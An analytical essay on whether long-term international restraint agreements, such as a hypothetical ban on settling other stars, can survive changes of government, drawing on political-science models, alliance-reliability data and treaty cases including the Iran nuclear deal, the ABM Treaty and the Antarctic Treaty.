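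The same fear of a hawk leads B to make concessions in the 2012 model and to attack in the 2018 one. In practice, B's choice probably depends on how much it must give up to help the dove and on whether fighting would settle anything. Space settlement is a worrying case because a launch permanently fixes part of the division, as Wolford assumes a decisive war does. B might therefore launch even while A has the most peaceful government it is ever likely to have.

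### When turnover helps

An expected change of government can also make agreement easier. Buisseret and Bernhardt (2018), in *Reelection and Renegotiation*, study a government that faces an election while it negotiates with a foreign government over a joint project. The foreign government pays for cooperation, and the price agreed before the election stands afterwards unless both governments accept a new one. The winner can seek a better price by threatening to abandon the project.

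The prospect of a new government can change whether the two sides sign a deal, or how they divide the gains, only if the deal can affect the vote. The effect then depends on which party is in office. Voters who already have a generous deal want a government that will preserve it, so generosity helps a party that is friendly to the project. When that party is in office, both governments want it to win, and if the election is close enough, they may sign even a deal whose immediate costs exceed its benefits.

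A hostile government has the opposite incentive. Winning good terms would make voters more comfortable with the friendly opposition, so it signs a worthwhile deal only if the election is far enough away. A government might therefore be most likely to sign a long reflection shortly before an election, if it favours the reflection and fears losing to a party that does not.

A harsh agreement can also make a hostile successor more likely, so the negotiators partly control $p$. Buisseret and Bernhardt cite the first Greek bailout, negotiated in 2010 by a government with a majority of fewer than ten seats. At the next election its party lost 119 seats, and in January 2015 the anti-bailout party Syriza came to power and immediately reopened the negotiations.

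Schub's *When Prospective Leader Turnover Promotes Peace* (2020) gives a different reason for patience. Peace also has costs, mostly military spending, which are high when a rival has an aggressive leader. If that leader will probably go soon, a state may do better to wait. The next leader may be milder, and if not, the state can still fight then with the weapons it has bought in the meantime. The World's *The leftovers* (2021) reports that when a rival spent heavily on its military, the yearly risk of war was about 2 percentage points lower after two changes of leader in the past ten years than after none. When military spending was low, turnover had no measurable effect.

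Schub's argument is persuasive if B loses little by waiting, but much less so if A is about to acquire engines that B cannot match, because fighting later may then be useless. The argument also requires B to expect a better government to follow. B has good reason to wait out a government it fears, but the signatories of a restraint agreement will often worry about losing a government they trust.

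#### Punishing the leader who cheated

McGillivray and Smith (2000), in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, argue that easily replaced leaders can make more reliable promises. Their model is a repeated prisoners' dilemma between two states. Each period, the states get 3 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both cheat. If only one cheats, it gets 4 and the other gets 1.

The usual way to enforce cooperation is to threaten to end it forever if anyone cheats once. A state that cheats gains 1 today and loses 1 in every later period. If the discount factor $\delta$, which measures how much the future counts, is at least 1/2, cheating brings no net gain, but states with a lower $\delta$ cannot cooperate at all.

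McGillivray and Smith change the target of the punishment. The other state refuses to cooperate only while the guilty leader remains in office, and it starts cooperating again as soon as a new leader takes over. Voters can therefore end the punishment by sacking the cheat. They will do so if the one-off cost of removal is no more than $\delta/(1-\delta)$, the value to them of restoring cooperation. That is 1 if $\delta$ is 0.5 and 9 if it is 0.9. A leader who knows this compares the gain from cheating with the loss of office. If $T$ is what a lone cheat gets, $R$ is the reward for cooperating and $\Psi$ is the value of being in office for one period, leaders cooperate when

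$$\delta \ge \frac{T-R}{T-R+\Psi}$$

With $\Psi = 10$, the minimum falls from 1/2 to 1/11. In equilibrium, voters remove any leader who cheats, even if they wanted the leader to cheat. This threat works only if both states can easily replace their leaders. If either cannot, the minimum returns to 1/2, so this mechanism would not help a democracy dealing with a governing AI that nobody could remove.

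A later article, *The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation*, extends the model to states that can cooperate to different degrees and cannot always tell whether the other side has cheated. Easily replaced leaders can still promise deeper and more reliable cooperation, because they lose their jobs if they are caught cheating.

McGillivray and Smith use Jordan to illustrate how cooperation resumes under a new leader. The Gulf states cut economic ties with Jordan after the Gulf War because King Hussein had refused to enforce sanctions on Iraq. When he died in February 1999, they quickly offered his son money and trade, although there was little sign that Jordan's policies would change. But the model's main prediction, that voters remove leaders who cheat, is hard to test because leaders who expect to lose their jobs for cheating will avoid it. Wu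 and Wolford (2018), in *Leaders, States, and Reputations*, describe the same difficulty with reputational penalties in general, since the most effective penalties are the ones least often observed.

For the fear of losing office to restrain leaders, they must also want to stay and be able to. A president in a final term has much less to lose. Conconi, Sahuguet and Zanardi find in *Electoral Incentives, Term Limits and the Sustainability of Peace* that this fear can restrain democratic leaders only if they are eligible for re-election.

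A more serious limitation of McGillivray and Smith's model is that everyone within a state has the same preferences about international outcomes. The model shows why an opportunist would resist temptation, but it does not cover a party that wins an election by promising to leave the agreement and whose supporters will reward it for doing so. So replaceable leaders may be less likely to cheat on their own initiative but still quite likely to be succeeded by someone who rejects the promise altogether.

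Punishing only the leader would be risky if the gain from the breach were permanent. In the prisoners' dilemma, cheating brings a one-time gain, but a country that seized another star system would keep it after removing the leader responsible, and its voters might think the exchange worthwhile. The other signatories would have to punish the country as well, which would give its voters much less reason to change leaders.

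### Ten signatories over a thousand years

A long reflection would probably have many signatories, and each one's future changes of government add to the risk that someone breaks the promise. Suppose that there are ten signatories, that each changes government every eight years, and that each change has a 2 per cent chance of bringing in a government that would break the promise despite the penalty. These figures are invented, and the real rate at which governments break inherited promises would have to come from the historical record.

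Together, the ten states have 10/8 = 1.25 changes of government a year. If each change has a 2 per cent chance of bringing in a government that breaks the promise, the first such government arrives after 50 changes on average, or 40 years. The chance that the promise lasts a century, with its 125 changes, is about 8 per cent. The chance that it lasts a thousand years is 0.98 to the power of 1,250, or about one in 90 billion.

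How small would the risk have to be for a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years? If $r$ is the risk per change,

$$(1-r)^{1250} = 0.9$$

which gives an $r$ of about 0.008 per cent. That is roughly one breaker in 12,000 changes of government, or one per country every 95,000 years.

Signatories could stop trusting one another long before the promise ends. A signatory watching the other nine sees a little over one change of government a year. The chance that at least one of the nine has turned against the agreement passes 5 per cent with the third change, in under three years. If this signatory would lose 5 by acting first and 100 by being too late, as in the war example, it would not wait for technology that was ten years away. The first state to break the agreement might therefore be one whose own government had never changed.

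These results depend on strong assumptions, including that each change of government is independent of the others. In reality, an expansionist ideology could win power in several countries at the same time. For the same average risk, that would make the agreement last longer, because the breakers would arrive together in fewer bad years. If all ten governments changed at once and always turned out alike, there would be 125 chances of failure in a thousand years instead of 1,250, and the agreement would have an 8 per cent chance of surviving. But if voters in B elect a breaker because they fear that A will elect one, each country's risk raises the other's, and the figure of 40 years becomes too optimistic.

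Nobody would know the true risk either. Suppose it is equally likely to be 4 per cent per change or zero. The average is still 2 per cent, but the chance of lasting a thousand years is now about one half, since the agreement is safe if the risk is zero. After 40 years without a breaker, an observer should be nearly 90 per cent confident that the risk is zero. Real risks are never exactly zero, but a long record of restraint would justify trusting the signatories more than the simple calculation allows.

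The risk could also rise over time as technology makes a breach easier and more profitable, or fall as restraint becomes a habit or rivals get to know each other. Wu, Licht and Wolford found that last effect within the terms of individual leaders. But the risk would have to fall quickly for most agreements to last. If the 2 per cent halved every century, the chance of lasting a thousand years would still be under 1 per cent, because most of the danger comes at the start. If it halved every eight years, the chance would be about two in three, and almost all the agreements that survived the first few decades would survive indefinitely.

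The simple calculation also assumes that a broken agreement is never repaired. Britain's Labour government came to office in 1974 promising to renegotiate the terms of membership in the European Economic Community, and it stayed in after winning concessions, as Buisseret and Bernhardt describe. Jordan's neighbours resumed cooperation after eight years. If the signatories could bring back nine out of ten governments that broke the agreement before they did permanent damage, the effective risk would fall to 0.2 per cent per change of government and the average time to failure would rise to 400 years. That is plausible for a government that expels inspectors or starts to build ships, but not for one that has already launched them.

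Finally, the agreement may survive a breach. If it failed only at the third breach, it would last 120 years on average. If only three of the ten signatories could reach another star, the first breach by one of those three would come after about 133 years. Agreements on trade or weapons often survive breaches because the remaining members can still gain from keeping to the terms. An agreement to leave the stars alone is less likely to survive one, because a launch is permanent.

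## What the record of alliances and treaties shows

The 2 per cent risk per change of government in the last calculation is a made-up number. The closest we have to real data on inherited promises comes from military alliances. States have signed more than 500 of them since 1815, most of the texts specify who must do what, and a war makes it fairly clear whether a government has kept its word. Alliances usually oblige a state to fight rather than to hold back, but like promises of restraint, they may have to be kept decades after signing by leaders who had no part in making them.

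### How often allies keep their word

In *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003), Leeds found that states fulfilled their alliance commitments about 75 per cent of the time in wars between 1816 and 1944. This was surprising because two studies from the 1980s had put the figure at 27 and 23 per cent, as Storm recounts in *Measuring alliance reliability* (2023), a review for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment. The earlier researchers had asked only whether a state joined its ally's war. Leeds looked at what each treaty required and excluded wars it did not cover, so a state that had promised help against one named enemy no longer counted as unfaithful for staying out of a war with another.

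Using updated data, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025) produced lower estimates still in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, finding that states honoured about two-thirds of the alliances triggered by war over two hundred years. Reliability was lower after 1945, particularly for alliances with many members, though a handful of closely related cases account for the drop in that group. They estimated reliability separately for whole alliances and for individual allies, a distinction that would matter a great deal for a long reflection. A country under attack still gets most of the help it expected if nine out of ten allies join the war, but an agreement to stay at home may be finished once one of its ten signatories launches a ship.

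Storm also cites Berkemeier and Fuhrmann, who found that states kept 50 per cent of alliance commitments between 1816 and 2003, and 41 per cent of promises to defend an ally. In their data, defence pacts were tested 59 times before 1945 and 43 times since. Storm quotes another rate, 13.95 per cent, which matches six promises kept in the 43 later tests. That would leave 36 kept out of 59 in the earlier period, or 61 per cent.

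Any decline in governments' trustworthiness is probably much smaller than these figures suggest. A state counts as having helped only if it contributed at least 1,000 troops or lost at least 100 in battle. By this standard, the United States has not honoured any alliance since 1945. But two of its five failures come from the 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador, both of which it had promised to defend. A third is the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, in which American forces supported Taiwan without joining the fighting. Most American defence treaties of that era require each party only to "act to meet the common danger", so it isn't obvious that the United States broke any promise.

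A more serious problem is that the sample leaves out alliances that deterred every attacker. Only 19 per cent of the defence alliances active after 1945 ever faced a test of this kind, compared with 53 per cent in the earlier period, and those that looked weak may have invited the attack that tested them. The 14 per cent is therefore the success rate among alliances that had already failed to deter an attacker.

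A restraint agreement would mislead observers in the opposite direction. A state without starships can keep a promise not to settle the stars without giving anything up, and fifty years of this would look like an excellent record. Only the years in which the state could have launched starships, and had some reason to, are evidence of restraint.

### New backers, old treaties

These percentages don't show whether changes of government contributed to the failures. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, tested this using alliances between two states from 1919 to 2001. They found that governments were more likely to end an alliance ahead of schedule after a leader with a different supporting coalition came to power, but only in non-democracies.

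This is probably the best evidence on type shifts and inherited promises. It covers decisions to abandon treaties in peacetime as well as in war, so it doesn't depend on the small, unusual set of alliances that came under attack.

In their later book, Leeds and Mattes studied alliances, trade, United Nations votes and sanctions. Trade was the only one of the four in which democracies and non-democracies alike became more likely to change policy when a leader with new backers took office.

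Mattes (2023) says in *Book Talk*, an interview about the book, that the data cover every country with more than 500,000 people from 1919 to 2018. New backers brought more change in all four areas, but the effect on sanctions appears only when the United States is excluded, because American sanctions tend to outlast the presidents who impose them.

Mattes argues that democracies change course less partly because successive leaders share some supporters. If two leaders each need 55 per cent of the voters, at least 10 per cent of voters must belong to both coalitions, whereas two dictators who each need 5 per cent of the population may have no supporters in common. Leaders with large coalitions also compete for voters in the middle, which makes their policies more similar.

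Promises also survive because other people stop leaders from breaking them. President Duterte of the Philippines announced that he would move away from the United States and towards China, but the alliance was so deeply rooted in the Philippine bureaucracy that the shift largely failed to happen. South African judges ruled that their government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's consent, and the country is still a member. In his first term, Donald Trump railed against NATO, but Congress voted overwhelmingly to support it and the United States stayed in. Opponents can protect a promise only if they have a say in breaking it, however, and Trump did take the country out of several agreements that a president could leave without asking Congress.

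The trade exception matters for a ban on settling other stars. Leeds and Mattes chose their four policies to differ in how sharply they divide society, how much control the leader has over them and how tightly international rules bind them. Few voters care how their country votes at the United Nations, but trade deals create winners and losers who know who they are. At first, few voters would care about a settlement ban either. Once engines existed and companies had investors and would-be colonists waiting, the ban would divide people much more as trade does. Democracies might then become less steady in upholding it at about the time it began to matter.

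### The dispute over democracies

Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, accept that alliances between democracies last longer but deny that this shows democracies are more reliable. States sign a formal treaty when it adds something to an informal understanding. If democracies are less dependable without a treaty, they have the most to gain from one, and they may sign treaties and maintain them longer for that reason. In the paper's main statistical test, democracies were less likely than other states to join their allies' wars.

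Leeds's 2003 study had found the reverse. In *Careful Commitments*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2015) trace much of the disagreement to which wars each study counted. Gartzke and Gleditsch's main analysis included any war involving a defence-pact ally, whether or not the treaty covered it. For example, when the United States joined the Southeast Asian defence treaty, it limited its obligation to cases of "communist aggression", so the treaty would not have required it to help Pakistan against India. Leeds would drop such a war from the sample, while Gartzke and Gleditsch's main analysis would record a failure to help.

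Gartzke and Gleditsch also tested an unfinished update of the treaty data and again found more violations by democracies. Chiba and colleagues reply that this relationship disappears from the same data under Leeds's research design. They also cite a conference paper that found no significant relationship in either direction after controlling for other known causes of violation. The evidence suggests that democracies break the specific promises they have made either somewhat less often than other states or about as often. A government that only wants to know whether a democracy will come to its aid has more reason to heed Gartzke and Gleditsch's findings.

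Another objection is that democracies may seem reliable because they tend to have peaceful neighbours. In *Peaceful Neighborhoods and Democratic Differences*, Gibler and Nieman modelled the effects of regime type and regional threat together, using alliance terminations from 1920 to 2001, and concluded that reliability depends on the level of threat. Democracies cluster in peaceful regions, where allies seldom ask for help. Peace may also encourage democracy, since a state that fears invasion tends to concentrate power and build up its army. In IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners*, Gibler and Nieman note that Poland raised its military budget by 60 per cent after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, despite President Biden's pledge to defend every inch of NATO territory.

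If they are right, geography deserves some of the credit that democratic institutions get for stable policy. Geography alone doesn't explain as easily why new coalitions matter in non-democracies, though a dangerous neighbourhood may also give new rulers more reason to switch sides. Either way, the objection is a problem for a long reflection, because the decades before the first launch would be like a quiet neighbourhood, and good behaviour then might not last through an arms race.

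Wu, Licht and Wolford's study of rival states found that disputes were more likely to escalate after an election had put the opposition in power. This is compatible with Leeds and Mattes's finding that democratic policy hardly changes under a new leader, because a rival can be uncertain about a new leader whose policy turns out to be the same as the old one's. A treaty may therefore survive the election but still be threatened by a crisis that the election provoked.

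In one line of research, new coalitions in autocracies are associated with abandoned alliances, but in the other, escalation was more likely under heirs from inside the old regime. In Binghamton University's account of the research, Amanda Licht explains that a ruler who has just seized power violently is busy with enemies at home, and that foreign governments see little point in testing someone who may soon be gone. An heir is secure enough to look abroad and, unlike a democratic heir, needn't serve the predecessor's constituents. An autocracy's partner should therefore probably worry more about losing the treaty after a coup, and more about conflict after an heir takes over.

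Democracies' steadiness may not last. Mattes worries that polarisation could leave too few centrist voters to keep successive governments' policies similar, and that some leaders may reverse a policy simply because the other side made it. A leader who weakens courts and legislatures also removes the people who would have resisted such reversals. The century of data comes mostly from democracies where these problems were milder.

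### Promises that states expect to keep

States choose what to sign, which weakens every compliance rate in this literature. Chiba and colleagues studied 536 alliances formed between 1815 and 2003 and found that 32 per cent obliged members only to consult one another in a crisis. With other factors held at their averages, an alliance had an estimated 20 per cent chance of being this weak kind if none of its founding members were democracies, 35 per cent if half were, and 55 per cent if all were. Democracies were also more likely to attach conditions to the defence pacts they signed, although that result is less certain because few defence pacts have only democratic members.

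The 1912 agreement between Britain and France is a good example of a consultation pact. Their military staffs planned for a joint war, but under the agreement's terms neither government would be breaking a promise if it stayed out. Chiba and colleagues think democratic leaders prefer such terms because voters can easily remove a leader who damages the country's reputation by breaking a promise, which makes these leaders more careful about what they promise.

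A state that signs only treaties it expects to keep can have a better record than one that signs everything, without being more trustworthy. Suppose that two states are offered the same 100 treaties and are equally likely to keep any treaty they sign. Either would keep 95 per cent of the 60 easy treaties and half of the 40 hard ones. The first state signs only the easy treaties and keeps 95 per cent of its promises. The second signs all 100 and keeps 57 easy treaties and 20 hard ones, or 77 per cent.

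A treaty for a long reflection would require a great deal of states for a very long time, and it would be most valuable if the states least willing to sign it did so. Compliance rates for promises that governments chose for themselves probably overstate how well they would keep one they joined under pressure. A careful democracy might also ask for an exception if another party launches first, or for the promise to lapse after thirty years. It would then be more likely to keep its promise but less restrained by it.

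Selection can also make treaties look more fragile than they would be under ordinary turnover. Chiba and colleagues mention research suggesting that democratic leaders who expect to lose office to opponents of cooperation choose especially strong commitments, so that their successors will find them harder to break. Such treaties are unusually likely to meet a hostile government, so they would skew the data if there were many of them.

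Political scientists distinguish between treaties that screen, attracting states that would have complied anyway, and treaties that constrain, changing what states do. Chiba and colleagues argue that the two effects are hard to separate because the states most open to constraint are also the most careful about which treaties they join. A change of government can in principle help separate them, since the new leaders inherit a treaty they did not choose. If they dislike the treaty but keep it, the treaty or the institutions around it must be part of the reason.

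The 2009 result for democracies could be an example of this. It could equally mean that the new leaders never disliked the alliance much, because their supporters overlapped with those of the old ones. A government elected specifically to leave a treaty would be a far better test, but such governments are too rare for us to learn much about them from statistics.

### When power and aims change together

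New governments also tend to arrive when other things are changing. A lost war can topple a junta, shrink the army and make an old alliance useless within a few months. A dataset will then show a new supporting coalition followed by a broken treaty, although the junta might also have dropped the treaty if it had stayed in power. Researchers can control for military strength and threat, but only as well as they can measure them, and a government may act on an expected threat that no dataset yet records.

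Germany shows how easily the effects of a new leader can be confused with the effects of outside events. Olaf Scholz replaced Angela Merkel in December 2021, and a few months later Germany promised to supply weapons to Ukraine and to raise its defence spending sharply. Mattes attributes the shift to Russia's invasion, though the dates alone would suggest that it came from the change of chancellor. Scholz's Social Democrats had been in Merkel's coalition, and his government had changed rather little before the invasion. Anyone who knows the case can separate the causes, but nobody can do that by hand for every country and year since 1919.

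The studies could exaggerate the effect of a new coalition if crises both bring new coalitions to power and break treaties, or understate it if a common threat keeps a new government in an alliance it would otherwise have left. The worst case for a restraint agreement was a greedy government that also had superior engines, and no published result isolates that combination.

### From decades to centuries

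The alliance studies can detect large effects, but a long reflection could fail because of very small ones. Suppose that researchers observe 300 changes of coalition in democracies, and that each adds half a percentage point to the chance that an alliance ends early. They should expect one or two extra terminations, too few to distinguish from chance, and would report no effect. Yet if each change of government carried a half per cent risk of ending the reflection, ten signatories with 125 changes between them per century would have only a 53 per cent chance of lasting a hundred years, and about a 0.2 per cent chance of lasting a thousand.

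More data of the same kind would not help much. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, those ten states needed a risk of about 0.008 per cent per change. If the true risk is $r$, the chance of seeing no breakers in $n$ changes is $(1-r)^n$. An observer who wants to be 95 per cent confident that the risk is no higher than $r$ must therefore see an unbroken run of about

$$n \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

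changes, which here comes to roughly 35,500. The first release of the dataset on leaders' sources of support, with its 2,412 leaders in 169 countries, contains at most about 2,240 changes. Had every one of those leaders kept every inherited promise, the record would still be compatible with a risk of 0.13 per cent per change, at which the agreement would have about a one in five chance of lasting the thousand years. And of course the real record is nowhere near perfect.

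A promise of restraint might be easier to keep than an alliance. A government that goes to war for an ally loses lives and money immediately, but it can keep a promise not to launch by doing nothing. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann found that states kept commitments of all types at a higher rate than defence promises alone, which implies that they kept the other types, such as promises to stay neutral, more often. The inertia that kept the Philippines close to the United States would also favour restraint, as long as only governments could build the ships. If private groups could build them too, each signatory would have to police its citizens for centuries, and a government could break the promise through neglect.

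The record is less useful for judging the consequences of a broken promise. A state that loses an ally can look for another or sign a new treaty with the next government, so even a very high compliance rate would mostly describe promises whose failure the parties could recover from.

A promise is more likely to survive a change of leader when the new leader needs many of the old leader's supporters, or when breaking the agreement requires the consent of a legislature, courts and officials who value it. These advantages are weaker when the issue divides voters as sharply as trade does. The historical evidence supports choosing and designing signatories with these conditions in mind, but it can't show how often promises will fail over the next thousand years.

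## Restraint agreements that met a new government

Most alliances oblige a state to act, so their record is only indirect evidence about promises of restraint. Agreements not to build or do something are rarer, and few have passed to a government that disliked them, so the evidence must come from individual cases. In three of the best known, an American president inherited an agreement from a predecessor of the other party, and it ended while he was in office. In three others, the promise survived a coup, a revolution or the end of the state that made it.

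### The Iran nuclear deal

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme. For fifteen years it would keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium and enrich it to no more than 3.67 per cent, enough for a power station but far below the roughly 90 per cent used in weapons. In return, the other governments promised to lift their nuclear sanctions and made a restraint commitment of their own, not to bring them back.

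In March 2015, before the nuclear deal with Iran was finished, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that President Obama would leave office in January 2017, and that the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen" an agreement Congress had not approved. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, replied that international law would still bind a new administration.

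Zarif was right about the rule on treaties, but the deal was not a treaty. The State Department later told Congress that the deal was an unsigned set of political commitments. Obama had no realistic prospect of getting the 67 Senate votes that a treaty needs. In September 2015, 58 senators voted to move ahead with a resolution rejecting the deal, two short of the number required.

Donald Trump had campaigned against the Iran nuclear deal, and he could leave it without anyone's approval. Congress had never repealed the American sanctions, so the deal depended on the president signing waivers every few months. In May 2018 Trump announced that he would stop signing them.

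Cheating by Iran is a poor explanation for the American withdrawal, because international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Israel had just revealed a stolen archive of Iranian weapons research, but most of it concerned work before 2004, and the five other governments saw the same evidence and stayed in the deal. The balance of power between Iran and the United States had not changed much since 2015. Trump's officials objected that the limits would expire and did not cover missiles, but Obama had known both things when he accepted them. Obama called the withdrawal a serious mistake on the day it happened. Together, these facts are strong evidence that his administration would have kept the promise in the circumstances in which Trump's broke it.

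Iran stayed within the limits for another year. It then exceeded them step by step, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. President Rouhani and Ayatollah Khamenei, who had accepted the deal, were both still in office, so Iran's breaches did not come from a change of government. When President Biden tried to revive the deal, Iranian negotiators asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave it. American officials answered that no president could give one, and the talks stalled in 2022.

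Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. That September, Britain, France and Germany used a clause in the deal to restore United Nations sanctions, and in October Iran declared that the deal had expired. The United States has since gone to war with Iran. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), the United States and China both said in September 2026 that Iran should honour its stated commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, which is a much vaguer promise than the one Iran was keeping in 2018.

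### The Agreed Framework with North Korea

The case of North Korea is less clear because both sides had grounds for complaint. Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its reactor at Yongbyon and stopped building two larger ones, which by American estimates could have produced plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. President Clinton's government promised to arrange two modern power reactors by a target date of 2003, and 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running. Both governments also promised to move towards normal relations.

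Republicans who disliked the Framework won both houses of Congress a few weeks later. They could not repeal it, since Clinton had not submitted it as a treaty, but they controlled the money for the oil. Deliveries often ran late, and workers poured the first concrete for the new reactors only in August 2002.

George W. Bush took office in 2001 with advisers who wanted a tougher policy toward North Korea. In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea with intelligence that it was secretly trying to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. The officials said the North Koreans had admitted it, which North Korea later denied. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments in November. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, restarted the reactor and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promise not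 to acquire nuclear weapons. It tested a bomb in 2006.

Members must give three months' notice to leave the treaty. North Korea had given notice in 1993 but suspended it one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. In 2003 it claimed that only one day of the notice period remained. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

Either the new American government or North Korean cheating could have ended the Framework. North Korea did have an enrichment programme. It showed an enrichment plant to visiting American scientists in 2010, and had probably begun buying the technology in the late 1990s, while Clinton was still in office. The Framework dealt mainly with plutonium, but it also committed North Korea to take steps to carry out an earlier agreement with South Korea that ruled out enrichment.

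Clinton's officials had responded differently to similar suspicions. In 1998 they suspected that North Korea was hiding a nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ri, so they negotiated a visit, found empty tunnels and kept the Framework going. They also had early signs that North Korea was interested in enriching uranium. John Bolton, a senior State Department official under Bush, wrote in his memoirs that the new intelligence was the hammer he had been looking for to shatter the Framework. Clinton's team, by contrast, would probably have challenged North Korea over uranium while trying to preserve the plutonium freeze. That might have kept the Framework alive for some years, but it would not have removed North Korea's reasons for wanting a bomb.

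### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The third agreement, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, ended even though the US Senate had approved it by 88 votes to 2. The United States and the Soviet Union had each promised not to build a defence of its whole territory against long-range missiles. They feared that a country with such a defence might strike first, or that its rival would build more missiles to get through it.

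A party to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty could leave with six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. Bush gave notice in December 2001, citing the danger of missiles from smaller hostile states and terrorists, and the treaty ended in June 2002 through withdrawal rather than breach. Thirty-two members of the House sued, arguing that he needed Congress's consent, but a federal judge dismissed the case.

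Russian cheating played no part in the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, as Russia was not cheating at the time. The Soviet Union had committed a serious violation in the 1980s, when it built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. President Reagan's government complained for years but stayed in the treaty, and the Soviet foreign minister eventually admitted the violation.

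Power had plainly shifted, however. The Soviet Union had broken up, and Russia could not afford to match a large American programme. Other circumstances had changed too. North Korea fired a long-range rocket over Japan in 1998, and Clinton responded by signing a law that made it official policy to deploy a national missile defence as soon as the technology allowed. But he tried to get Russia to amend the treaty, and in 2000 he left the deployment decision to his successor. Bush had campaigned on building the defence with or without Russian agreement.

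The American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty seems to combine the same two changes as the earlier example, in which a greedier government inherits better engines. A Democratic successor to President Clinton would probably have kept negotiating for some time, and a Republican facing the Soviet Union at full strength might have hesitated. The United States faced a modest penalty. President Putin called the withdrawal a mistake, and Russia abandoned START II, a treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. But the two countries had signed a new agreement on nuclear reductions a few weeks earlier.

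### Antarctica under juntas and democracies

The Antarctic Treaty has survived far more violent changes of government. Twelve governments signed it in 1959, including those of Argentina, Chile, South Africa and the Soviet Union. They promised to use the continent only for peaceful purposes, to carry out no nuclear explosions there and to make no new territorial claims. The treaty froze existing claims, so no government had to give one up, and it allowed any of the twelve to inspect any other's stations.

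Argentina, Chile and South Africa all stayed in the Antarctic Treaty through changes of regime. Argentina's armed forces seized power in 1962, 1966 and 1976, and democracy returned in 1983. Chile went from an elected socialist president to General Pinochet in 1973 and back to elected government in 1990. White minority rule ended in South Africa in 1994. Russia took over the Soviet Union's place in the treaty. Argentina and Britain, whose Antarctic claims overlap, left Antarctica out of their 1982 war over the Falkland Islands.

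The juntas did want more than the treaty gave them. In 1977 Argentina's military government flew a pregnant woman to one of its Antarctic bases so that her child would be born on the territory it claimed, and Chile's junta later did something similar. Under the treaty, such acts add nothing to a country's claim, but they gave nationalist governments something to show their supporters without breaking the treaty.

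This record is limited evidence that governments keep promises of restraint. No government has yet found anything in Antarctica worth mining in defiance of everyone else, and missiles are easier to station almost anywhere else, so countries have had little reason to break the promise in sixty years. The members did make it stricter in 1991 by banning mining, after some of them had signed an agreement that would have allowed it under supervision. A large and accessible mineral find would properly test whether they keep it.

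### The Soviet arsenal after the Soviet Union

Ukraine had much more to gain by refusing. In July 1991 the Soviet Union and the United States signed START I, which required deep cuts in their long-range nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union dissolved five months later, leaving about 1,900 strategic warheads in Ukraine, 1,400 in Kazakhstan and fewer in Belarus. None of the three had negotiated the treaty, and it was unclear under the law of state succession whether they were bound by it.

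The United States and the four states that held the weapons dealt with this by making a new promise. Under the Lisbon Protocol of May 1992, Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan became parties to START I, and the last three agreed to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) as states without nuclear weapons. Belarus and Kazakhstan joined the NPT fairly quickly.

In November 1993, Ukraine's parliament approved START I with a long list of conditions and denied that Ukraine had to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Two months later, the American, Russian and Ukrainian presidents agreed that Russia would supply fuel for Ukraine's power reactors in exchange for the warheads, the United States would help pay for dismantling the missiles, and both countries would give assurances about Ukraine's borders. Parliament then dropped most of its objections.

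Ukraine had not yet carried out its promise to give up its nuclear weapons when Leonid Kuchma defeated President Kravchuk in July 1994. As prime minister in 1993, Kuchma had suggested that Ukraine keep its 46 newest missiles for a time. But after becoming president he asked parliament to approve the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it did so by a huge majority that November. The last warheads left Ukraine in June 1996 and Belarus a few months later.

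Kuchma's choice was partly due to Ukraine's weakness. Russia controlled the launch codes, Ukraine could not easily maintain the warheads, and its economy was collapsing. Keeping the weapons would have isolated the country when it badly needed money and recognition. But Ukraine still gave up a real option, because it might well have gained control of some of the weapons within a year or two.

The assurances that Ukraine received in return were less durable. In 2014 protesters drove Ukraine's president from office and Russia seized Crimea. President Putin suggested that if Ukraine had undergone a revolution, it was a new state with which Russia had signed no binding documents. The argument was legally very weak, because Ukraine was still the same state and the assurances were about its territory. Unlike the Bolsheviks, who had claimed that their own revolution freed them from their predecessors'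 debts, Putin claimed that a revolution in another country freed Russia from its promises to that country.

A change of regime can also improve compliance, so a new government is not always a danger to its rivals. *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from the American free-market think tank R Street, recounts how the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest germ-weapons programmes in the world. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the first president of independent Russia, admitted the violation and ordered an end to the programme, though Western governments have doubted that all of it stopped.

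### Revolutionary Iran and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The shah's government ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970. Within weeks of overthrowing the monarchy in 1979, the revolutionaries took Iran out of CENTO, a Western-backed alliance, and later that year they cancelled its defence agreement with the United States. They stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, although they could have left with three months' notice. Iran remained a member through eight years of war with Iraq, which attacked it with chemical weapons, and after the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal in 2018.

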